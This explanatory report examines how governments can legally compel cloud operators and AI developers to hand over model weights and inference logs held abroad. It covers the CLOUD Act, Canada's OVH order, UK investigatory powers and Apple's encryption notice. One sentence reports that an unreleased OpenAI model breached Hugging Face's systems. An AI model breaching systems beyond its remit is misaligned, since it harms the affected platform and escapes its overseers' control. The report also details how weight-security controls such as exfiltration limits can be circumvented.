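# Legal compulsion and the confidentiality of AI model weights held abroad

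## What a model leaves in another country, and who might demand it

AI companies run many of their models in data centres outside their own country. This puts a copy of each model on machines there, where the service also accumulates records of what its users ask. The copy and the records are then in the territory of another state, which has courts, police, regulators and, in a crisis, emergency powers. If its government wants them, it can serve an order on whoever holds them rather than break in.

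The developer is the company that trained and owns the model, and the home government is the government of the country where the developer has its seat. The operator is the company that runs the data centre or cloud service, and the host government is the government of the country where the machines are located. Any state can be a host. For example, if a French developer rents machines in Virginia, the host government is that of the United States.

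### Weights and logs

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months of computation until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer, and so without the developer's filters and monitoring. They also need the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights. Nobody can recall a copy once it is out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights deserve special protection. Producing them takes huge amounts of computation, data and know-how. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a finished copy cost less than half a cent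 per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Besides its weights, a model leaves behind inference logs, which are records made when the trained model is run. They contain users' inputs and the model's outputs, along with account names, times and network addresses. A developer could in principle keep no logs, but it has reasons to keep some for billing, fault-finding and safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, lists log retention among the means of detecting and remedying misuse. Weights and logs will interest different officials. A detective wants to know what a suspect typed and has no use for the weights, while a ministry that wants its own copy of a leading model may not care who the users are.

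### Why the machines are abroad

Distance is one reason to run a model in another country. A round trip by fibre to a server 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second, which matters for voice services and for software agents that call a model many times in a row. Data-residency rules also require some customers to keep certain data in the country, so a model that reads those data must run there. These rules keep the resulting logs within reach of the local authorities.

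Energy and money explain the largest sites. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in late 2024 on forecasts that AI data centres worldwide would need 130 gigawatts more power by 2030, while total US generation would grow by only about 30 gigawatts. Gulf states build power stations quickly, require fewer permits and have capital to invest. Their investment often involves state-linked firms. Abu Dhabi's G42, for example, was building data centres as part of a $1.5 billion deal with Microsoft, and Google had announced a partnership with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

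The experts who spoke to Transformer expected weights to be harder to secure abroad, but their main worry was that China would steal the models. One expert, Konstantin Pilz, added that the country housing the machines gains influence over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written for the AI policy think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich expect energy and permitting limits to push many data centres outside the West, and they too write about theft and sabotage by hostile states. Both accounts largely omit the possibility that a host country could simply ask for the weights.

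### Where the weights are while the model runs

When a model is in service, its weights are in several places at once. The developer sends them over a network to the host country as an encrypted file, which the operator stores on disks, normally still encrypted. When the service starts, the machines decrypt the file and load the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic. The weights are usually split across many chips because one chip cannot hold them all. They stay in memory in usable form for as long as the service runs, and each additional set of machines running the model holds another copy.

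Encryption on disk and on the network protects against someone who takes a drive or taps a cable, but much less against someone who holds the key or controls the running machine. Confidential computing is meant to address this weakness by isolating memory in hardware so that even the operator cannot read it.

### An example deployment

Suppose a US developer's model runs on machines owned by a US cloud company, the operator. The machines are in a host country, in a building owned by a firm with ties to the host state. The operator does business there through a local subsidiary, which employs local staff to look after the equipment.

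| Party | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights, at home; the decryption keys, if it has kept them; no hardware in the host country |
| Operator (US parent) | Ownership of the machines; remote administration of them; often the service that stores the keys |
| Operator's local subsidiary | Day-to-day possession of the machines, disks and any logs on them; local contracts and licences |
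| Local staff | Badges, tools, physical access to the racks, perhaps some administrator passwords |
| State-linked firm | The building, its doors and cameras, power and cooling |
| Host government | None of the equipment; legal authority over everyone in the country, and influence over the building's owner |
| Home government (US) | None of the equipment; legal authority over the developer and the operator's parent |

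The developer has the most to lose but has no staff on site, so it relies on people who work for another company and live under another government. Some developers do have a local presence. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider, for EU purposes, of the OpenAI models that EU rules class as carrying systemic risk. That gives European authorities a company to which they can send demands, though a company can be the legal provider without possessing the weights.

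### Compulsion and theft

A thief depends on the defender not noticing, whereas a government using its legal powers tells the recipient what it wants and threatens a fine, loss of a licence or prison for refusal. It may also impose a secrecy duty, a legal ban on telling the customer or the public that the order exists. In the example, the local subsidiary could then hand over a copy without the developer knowing.

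A legal order can undermine many ordinary security measures. When Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights for the Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, one of its measures was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that an attempt to copy them out should show up as unusual traffic, which Anthropic can block. This is a sensible defense against hackers. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a hacker has to get all of it past the monitoring. But the alarm only helps if the person who answers it wants to stop the transfer. A technician under a legal order may have started the transfer with valid credentials, and at ten gigabits a second it takes less than half an hour. The technician can also hand over the disks, in which case the weights stay confidential only if they are encrypted and whoever demanded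 them can't get the keys.

The recipient of a legal order has some advantages that a burglary victim lacks. The order comes from an identifiable authority and has a legal basis, and in many countries the recipient can challenge it in court. A disclosure order covers only what the recipient has or controls, so a developer can limit what an order could obtain by deciding in advance who will have what. If the developer learns of the order, it can also turn to its own government.

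The boundary between legal compulsion and force blurs when a state is in turmoil. According to RAND, on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The new rulers might well have called that an exercise of public authority, though the distinction would have made little difference to the staff.

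### RAND's list of attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights. These fall into nine categories and range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop:

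- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and disloyal insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state agencies.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable agencies. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this.

The list of attacks has no separate entry for legal demands. The closest is "Organizationally approved access", in the category on human intelligence. RAND defines this as access that some or all of a company's executives knowingly grant. The entry is only a few lines long. It mentions companies that take payment for such access, often covertly, but its example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet use with court authorisation. The list therefore includes a case of lawful interception by the US government on its own soil.

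The entry before it, "Organizational leverage attacks", is less like legal compulsion than it sounds. It covers an adversary that builds up financial or legal leverage over a company, say through an investment or grant that looks innocent, and later uses it to force access. The company may never realise what has happened. RAND's example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used its legitimate business with US companies to steal trade secrets. The host country's state-linked landlord could attempt something similar without relying on a statute.

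Other entries in the list also involve state power. RAND observes that governments may legally require suppliers to undermine the security of their products, and that a state can threaten an employee with jail. Its entry on physical access to devices cites US border officers who detained an American employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on his return from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his work phone.

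Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign nation trying to copy weights secretly. RAND warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil will have a "significantly harder time" than its discussion implies. In the example, the developer is based elsewhere, but the warning seems to apply to its weights too because they are on the host's soil. The five levels do not easily account for this risk because they rank attackers by skill and resources. A small state with few hackers would rank low even though its courts could issue orders binding everyone in the building.

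### What the developers plan for

Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually explicit about which attackers it did not cover. ASL-3, the standard for more dangerous models, had to protect weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not have to protect them against state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through novel attacks or by compromising insiders. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process weights or were allowed to request temporary access. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders, according to Anthropic's version history. The 2025 policy would probably have excluded a technician acting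 under a host government's order.

Anthropic set the limit there because it expected its testing to confirm that models at this level would not add much to the harm such states could already do. That reasoning is about weapons and does not apply to a host that wants the model for its economy or its police. The policy did require Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data centre would meet the same criteria, but the same exclusions applied.

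Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. One of them is security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself promises, at the highest capability threshold, "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. States are thus more prominent than in the 2025 version, but the danger is still theft of weights or unauthorised access to them. An official with a valid order would say that the access was authorised. The public might not hear of such an order, because Anthropic may redact its published risk reports to comply with national security restrictions, although it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists.

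OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 describes encryption of weights at rest and in transit, approval by several people, staff screening and physical inspections. Its security section names no state attacker and does not mention legal demands. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, its main document on severe risks, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of an earlier revision, complained that OpenAI did not discuss which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not.

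The security measures in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are meant to prevent "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" of weights. For misuse risks, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the standard is now RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Google may also accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what comparable models receive. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres.

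Some of these controls would nonetheless hinder a government. If access to the weights requires two approvals and one of the approvers works in California, a technician in the host country cannot carry out a government order alone. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the most capable models include controls that restrict even a company's chief executive. Such controls work the same way whether the insider is malicious or under orders. How well they work against a host government depends on whether it can compel the parent company and the second approver, as well as the technician and the subsidiary.

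## Which governments can give orders to whom

A host government can order the technician in the building to open a rack. Whether it can also compel the second approver in California depends on its jurisdiction, meaning its legal authority over people, companies and events. Several countries can have jurisdiction over the same data centre, and their orders may conflict.

### Territory, nationality and control

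*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two principles of international law that matter for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there, so the host government has a claim to jurisdiction over the machines and everyone who works on them, whatever their nationality. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The US government therefore has a claim to jurisdiction over an American cloud company's machines in Abu Dhabi, as does the French government over a French company's machines in Montreal.

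Territory and nationality help determine whom a state can order. The recipient has to hand over what it controls, so a file's location matters less than who can log in and copy it. The US test is "possession, custody or control", a phrase that US courts have long applied to documents in civil lawsuits. Courts disagree about how far control extends. Some require a legal right to obtain the document, while others require only that the company could get it in practice. If a subsidiary can get a file from head office just by asking, the choice of test may decide the case.

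A state can have a good legal claim but no means of enforcing it. International law gives states some freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but very little freedom to act there. A Canadian lawyer writes in *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025) that French police would probably arrest Canadian officers who turned up in Paris with a warrant from Ontario. A state can still punish whoever is within its reach, for example by fining a local subsidiary or arresting an executive at the airport, but a company with no staff, assets or business in the country has little to fear from its orders. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a claim gives a government actual control depends on its enforcement power, companies' cooperation and agreements between states.

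### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but asked the court to quash the warrant for the emails, which it had stored on a server in Dublin because of the country the user entered when signing up. The courts never established who the user was or where the user lived.

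Microsoft's staff could have retrieved the emails without leaving the United States. Microsoft argued that a warrant authorises the search of a place, and that this place was in Ireland, where American warrants have no force. The Justice Department replied that this kind of warrant works more like a subpoena, because it requires a company in the United States to produce what it controls. Two judges accepted the government's argument in 2014, but a federal appeals court rejected it in July 2016. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and the court found no sign that Congress meant that law to apply abroad. The court saw the law as protecting users' privacy, which would be invaded in Ireland, where the emails were stored.

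The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) became law on 23 March. The government then obtained a new warrant under the Act, and on 17 April the Court declared the case moot.

### The CLOUD Act

The Act settled the argument in the government's favour by adding section 2713, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications, and any record or other information about a customer or subscriber, that are within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. It applies to electronic communication services, such as email, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. It isn't limited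 to American companies, so a French cloud company could be ordered to comply if it did enough business in the United States for US courts to have jurisdiction over it.

Section 2713 extends the reach of existing orders, mainly those under section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, without creating new kinds. Under section 2703, investigators need a warrant to obtain emails that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. The statute allows weaker orders for some other content if investigators notify the customer, but prosecutors have generally sought warrants for content of any age since a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, *United States v. Warshak*.

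The Act also gave providers a narrow way to object when an order would make them break another country's law. The provider has 14 days to file a motion to modify or quash the order. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and offers providers a similar right to object. Even then, the judge weighs the interests of both countries, the likely penalties abroad and the importance of the data to the investigation, and may enforce the order. Providers facing a conflict with the law of any other country can rely only on older, less certain principles of comity, the respect that courts give to foreign law.

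Executive agreements deal with requests in the opposite direction. US law normally forbids American providers from giving the contents of communications directly to a foreign government. British police who wanted a suspect's emails from an American company used to send a request through both governments and then wait for a US court. The agreement with the United Kingdom, in force since October 2022, lifts that ban for qualifying British orders, so the company can answer them directly. A similar agreement with Australia took effect in January 2024.

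Under the British agreement, each of these orders must concern a serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and must name a specific person, account or device. British orders may not target a US person anywhere in the world or anyone in the United States, and may not target someone else to get such a person's data. US orders under the agreement may not target people in the United Kingdom. Since the Act counts a corporation incorporated in the United States as a US person, the British government could hardly use the agreement to demand an American developer's weights from its cloud provider. But the agreement leaves both governments' other powers intact, including British powers over machines in Britain.

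### Whether the Act covers model weights

Congress wrote the main definitions in 1986, with email and rented computer time in mind, so a court would have to apply them to weights by analogy. Suppose a French developer keeps its weights with a US cloud company in a Paris data centre, and US prosecutors serve a warrant on the cloud company at its American headquarters. (If the developer were American, they could subpoena it directly and would have little need of the Act.)

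The cloud company must provide a covered service. Section 2711 defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system. Commercial cloud services fit this definition easily. A data centre that serves one developer under a private contract fits less well, and a developer that stores its own weights on its own machines is not serving a customer.

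The weights must also be a kind of data that the Act covers. The Act is about communications and customer records, and although a weights file is neither a message nor a fact about a customer, US law defines an electronic communication very broadly, as almost any transfer of data over a wire or similar system. Section 2703 covers such material when a remote computing service holds it for the customer who sent it, so a weights file that the developer uploaded seems to qualify. Weights that the developer trained on the provider's machines probably qualify too, because the section also covers material created by processing what a customer sent. US investigators already use these warrants for ordinary files in online storage, and there is no obvious reason to give a weights file more protection than a spreadsheet.

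The section on remote computing may not apply if the cloud company sells the developer's model to its own customers. It covers data that a provider holds solely to store or process for a customer, and a company with a licence to sell the model arguably also holds the weights for its own business. Prosecutors could then use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant, and the company's control over its files matters for those too.

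It may be hard to establish that a cloud company controls the weights if the developer has encrypted them and kept the key. The company can then hand over only an unreadable file, and the CLOUD Act does not require it to decrypt the file. While the model is running, the company's machines hold the weights in usable form, but extracting them may take new engineering. An order to do that engineering would be an assistance order rather than a disclosure order.

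The warrant requirement is probably the greatest obstacle to obtaining weights under the Act. Weights could be evidence if, for instance, prosecutors suspected the developer of stealing a rival's model. A government that simply wants a leading model for its own use has no such ground, and a warrant alone would not entitle it to put the copy into service. The Act therefore plausibly reaches weights stored with a cloud company, but only as evidence in a criminal case. Inference logs fit its wording more easily because they are largely users' communications and account records. Intelligence laws such as Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and China's National Intelligence Law do not depend on evidence of a crime.

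### The Canadian order against OVHcloud

Countries other than the United States also demand data from abroad. The Canadian law firm Osler, in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, cites a British law on overseas production orders and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, under which a court in one member state can order a cloud provider in another to produce data wherever they are stored. The most contested recent example is Canada's demand for data from a European company.

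On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVH, a French cloud company, and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The RCMP, which was conducting a national security investigation, did not ask for the contents of any communications.

OVH objected that the subsidiary did not control the data and that the French parent did not operate in Canada. It also faced a conflict of laws, because a French "blocking statute" of 1968 forbids companies to give foreign authorities sensitive economic information outside official channels. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the penalties are up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation. The French economy ministry confirmed in two letters that direct disclosure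 to the RCMP would be illegal. The justice ministry promised to speed up a request under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, the official channel for obtaining evidence abroad. OVH had already preserved the data.

On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey nevertheless upheld the order against both companies. She held that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, citing the group's data centres there and a website that presents OVH as one global business. She found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data because it had previously helped the police with foreign IP addresses and could have data preserved. She accepted that the French statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, since France rarely enforces it. In her view the police could choose between the treaty and a production order.

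The lawyer behind privacylawyer.ca, who advises companies on police demands, thinks the judge went wrong at nearly every step. The idea of virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia case in which Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had agreed in advance to comply, whereas OVH had refused. A Quebec court had recently required a Canadian bank to produce a foreign subsidiary's records, but that order went to a parent company, which controls its subsidiary, and a subsidiary has no such control over its parent. He argues that past help doesn't establish control either, just as borrowing a tool from one's parents for a friend doesn't give one control of the tool. He suggests that subsidiaries will now be wise to refuse to help informally, in case a court later counts that help as control.

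This criticism seems strongest on control, because the Canadian subsidiary, according to heise online, had no technical access to the data. If other courts followed the Ontario ruling, a local subsidiary that had once obtained a decryption key from head office might struggle to argue that such keys were beyond its control. A developer could reduce that risk by never letting local staff request keys. However, a lower court made the ruling, which concerned customer records and did not deal with a company's own trade secrets.

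Canadian law is unsettled on whether production orders bind foreign companies. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wrote in March that these orders have no force outside Canada and that Google, which is based in California, has no legal duty to obey them. Yet McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes an earlier case in which the court was willing to order Snapchat to produce information that was stored in California and could not be accessed from Canada. Parliament has been considering a bill, *An Act respecting lawful access* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), which a committee amended and presented to the House of Commons in June. Geist expects its provision on cross-border investigations to weaken privacy safeguards.

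OVH applied to the Ontario Superior Court for a review of the ruling at the end of October 2025. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. The company said it would contest the charges but did not mention the outcome of its application. It maintains that its subsidiaries are legally independent, so the law of the place where data are stored governs those data. Because OVH has two data centres in Canada, it cannot simply ignore a conviction there.

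### Microsoft's testimony in France

Many European customers assumed that data stored in Europe were safe from American orders. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the official hearing notice, also lists Pierre Lagarde, the company's technical director for the public sector. The senators were interested in data that reach Microsoft through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public institutions.

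PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Microsoft's Anton Carniaux, when asked, could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. Microsoft would have to comply with a valid American order. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and CLOUD Act*, he added that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing transparency reports in 2013.

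His answer caused a stir, but it only described the law as it had stood since 2018. No company can promise to disobey its home government. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, gave sworn evidence to a National Assembly inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She stressed the limits of the CLOUD Act and said that any request for content needs a judge and probable cause of a specific serious crime. She was broadly right about judges, given prosecutors' practice, but US warrants are not limited to serious crimes. She also testified that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, and that it does not give them customers' encryption keys.

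At the same hearing the companies described cloud services designed to avoid the problem. The French companies Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology, but Microsoft has no shares in it and no operational control over it. Google's equivalent, S3NS, belongs to the French defence group Thales, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. If the US government ordered Microsoft or Google to produce data held by these services, each could reply that it had neither possession nor control of the data. A US developer that put its weights on such a service would still be subject to US orders, and the French government, as host, could serve orders on the French operator.

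In November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told US diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that he warned that France's cloud certification and a draft EU law could exclude American companies from some government contracts.

### How many foreign data centres have American operators

Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity a government could reach through the companies that run data centres. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, including supercomputers and cloud services. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about "sovereign" computing projects, and where it found nothing clear they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand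 and recorded who ran the facility or provided cloud services there. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment as a rough measure of size. The projects were worth $360 billion in total.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible |
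| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies thus run relatively few of the projects but many of the largest. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Some operators are unidentified, so the US share of value could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about three quarters of the value.

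The researchers combined their result with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives about 76% of world capacity over which the US government might claim jurisdiction. This figure is much less reliable than it looks, because it combines a share of computing capacity with a share of investment and because China probably reports many of its projects incompletely. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so later projects are absent.

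The study also defines "operator" broadly, which makes it hard to use the figure to measure who could hand over weights. Its likely operators include Amazon's cloud business, which controls the machines its customers use, and Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own. The study calls both kinds of company a "jurisdictional hook". An order to Equinix might yield a list of visitors and a key to the cage that holds a customer's machines, but usually not the files on them.

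### The example deployment

In the example of a US developer whose model runs abroad, the host government has its strongest claim over the people and companies closest to the machines, who may be unable to read the weights. The US government has its strongest claim over the companies that hold the original weights and the keys. The table covers the case where the weights are encrypted on disk and neither local staff nor the local subsidiary can obtain the key.

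| Party | Orders from the host government | Orders from the US government | What the party could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (US) | Hard to enforce unless it has staff, assets or business in the country | Yes, directly | Original weights, keys, and any logs it receives |
| Cloud company (US parent) | A claim is likely because it does business there; enforceable mainly through local assets and the subsidiary | Yes, including for customer data held abroad | Encrypted files and logs; keys if it runs the key service |
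| Building owner (state-linked firm) | Yes | Usually only if it does business in the United States | Entry records, camera footage, and access to the racks |
| Local subsidiary | Yes | Mainly through its parent, which controls it | Machines, encrypted disks, and any readable logs stored locally |
| Local employee | Yes, personally | Rarely, unless a US citizen; usually only through instructions from the employer | Whatever the employee's badge and passwords open |

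The cloud company could receive conflicting orders. If the host government demanded a decryption key from the subsidiary, the subsidiary could truthfully answer that it had none. The host government might then argue, as the Canadian police did in the OVH case, that the whole group was present in the country and could get the key from headquarters. It could not send officers to California to force the second approver to give approval, but it could fine the subsidiary or prosecute its managers until the parent decided to stop resisting. The parent's own government might meanwhile forbid it to comply.

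If a French developer rented machines in Virginia from the same US cloud company, these obstacles would largely disappear. The operator, its staff and the machines would all be under US jurisdiction, and the operator would have no foreign parent to ask for permission. France could give orders to the developer, but would have to ask the US government for anything that only the operator could produce. The developer's main protection would be to keep the key in France, but the weights would still be exposed in the machines' memory while the model was running.

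## Orders to hand over data and orders to help

A disclosure order requires the recipient to hand over something it already has or controls, while an assistance order requires it to do something new, such as build a means of access, change software or remove encryption. The local subsidiary in the example deployment has no key, so it can comply with a disclosure order by handing over an unreadable file. But an assistance order could require it to copy the weights out of the machines' memory while the model runs.

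Orders to hand over data and orders to help overlap. If the subsidiary's administrators can already read a running machine's memory, a court may decide that they control the weights and only have to copy them. If the hardware prevents administrators from reading the memory, the same demand would require them to build a way to access it. A developer can therefore influence how much new work a government would have to order. National laws differ in how much work they allow a government to demand, and from whom.

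### British notices, warrants and keys

Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a warrant authorises taking data, while a separate technical capability notice requires a company to be ready to carry out warrants it later receives. Before giving a notice, the home secretary must consult the company, consider the cost and technical feasibility, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve it.

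Only "telecommunications operators" and postal companies can receive these notices, but "telecommunications operator" is a very broad term. The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) applies it to cloud services and to foreign companies that serve people in the UK. A cloud company with a London data centre would qualify. An AI developer with British users probably would too, because the Act counts signals between a person and a thing as communications. The code exempts services with fewer than 10,000 users from the most intrusive notices, and a data centre with a single customer might try to rely on that exemption.

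*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list the duties a notice can impose. A company may have to be able to start intercepting within one working day, and to monitor up to one in 10,000 of its British users at once. These interception duties suit chatbot conversations but not a weights file. A separate list covers equipment interference, the official term for hacking or otherwise getting into a device. It applies to "communications, equipment data or any other information", which clearly includes a weights file. Section 99 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has similar wording for the warrants themselves.

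An intelligence agency would still need grounds for the warrant, such as national security or serious crime. Economic well-being is a valid ground only where it is also relevant to national security. A ministry that simply wanted a free copy of a leading model should not meet this requirement, though an agency that wanted to examine a foreign model because it might help people make weapons could well do so.

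The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* reaches further abroad for logs than for weights. Under section 255, the home secretary can ask a British court to enforce a notice against an overseas company if the notice concerns interception or communications data (who contacted whom, when and how). If it concerns equipment interference, the court can enforce it only against someone in the UK. In the example, with the UK as host, the court could enforce such a notice against the subsidiary but not against the developer in California.

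Encryption limits what the subsidiary can be told to do. According to the code, a notice can require a company to remove only encryption applied by the company or on its behalf. A developer that encrypts its weights before sending them is therefore better protected than one that relies on the cloud company's encryption service.

Section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* also lets British authorities demand access to encrypted material that they have lawfully obtained, or are likely to. They can order anyone they reasonably believe has the key to make the material readable and, in some circumstances, to surrender the key. The permitted grounds include the country's economic well-being, even without a link to national security. Refusal can bring up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. But this is a disclosure order, so it achieves little if the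 only key is in California.

The home secretary can also give a "national security notice", which may require a company in the UK to take almost any step that helps an intelligence service. The Act forbids using a notice mainly to obtain the weights if taking them would normally require a warrant.

A company that receives a notice may not reveal its existence without the home secretary's permission, so the cloud company could not warn the developer. It could ask for a review, which must normally finish within 180 days. During the review it would not have to build anything new, but it could not make changes that reduced its ability to help with warrants. Moving the weights out of the country during that time might break this rule.

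### The British orders to Apple

Apple's dispute with the British government is the best-documented test of an assistance order against a foreign company. Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups in its own data centres, so it can answer a warrant. Its optional Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keeps the keys to backups, photos and most other data only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot hand over that data in readable form.

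In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice that required it to maintain access to users' data in decrypted form. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February and reported that it covered users worldwide. Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK and announced that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off, but it continued to offer ADP elsewhere. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that Apple had in effect complied, at least for British users.

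Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The government wanted to keep the claim's existence secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. It revealed that Apple was suing the home secretary over the power to give such notices, but did not confirm that Apple had received one. Campaigners brought a parallel case. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* calls the surveillance powers dangerous and disproportionate.

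The US government took Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September and that the US government was no longer pressing the UK to back down. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the new order was believed to apply only to the UK. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

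On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew this. The judges inferred that the government itself had authorised the press briefings, so official confirmation would tell its adversaries little. They agreed to keep the notice's contents secret.

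No court has yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not allow the government to regulate how secure a company makes its services, and that the notice interferes too much with human rights. The government says Apple need only keep its existing ability to help the police. But Apple has no such ability for accounts that use ADP, and would have to regain access to the keys.

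Apple had a way out because it could withdraw one feature from one country and keep selling phones there. A developer could also withdraw its model, but would do best to do so before receiving a notice. Apple's change made its users' data easier to obtain, whereas deleting the weights would prevent the government from obtaining them.

Apple also received the notice directly, whereas a developer may learn of a notice served on its cloud company only through a leak. Even Apple needed British permission to brief the US government. Carmichael and colleagues cite a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that the UK had allowed Apple to brief the attorney general, the vice-president and their staff but barred it from discussing further details with Congress.

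American pressure seems to have faded once the demand no longer covered Americans. An American developer might get more lasting support, because its weights are an American asset wherever they are stored.

### Australia's three requests

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 has three main instruments. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already give, and a technical capability notice compels it to build a new capability. The police or the domestic intelligence agency ASIO can issue an assistance notice. The attorney-general issues a capability notice, with the communications minister's approval. Neither notice needs a judge's approval in advance.

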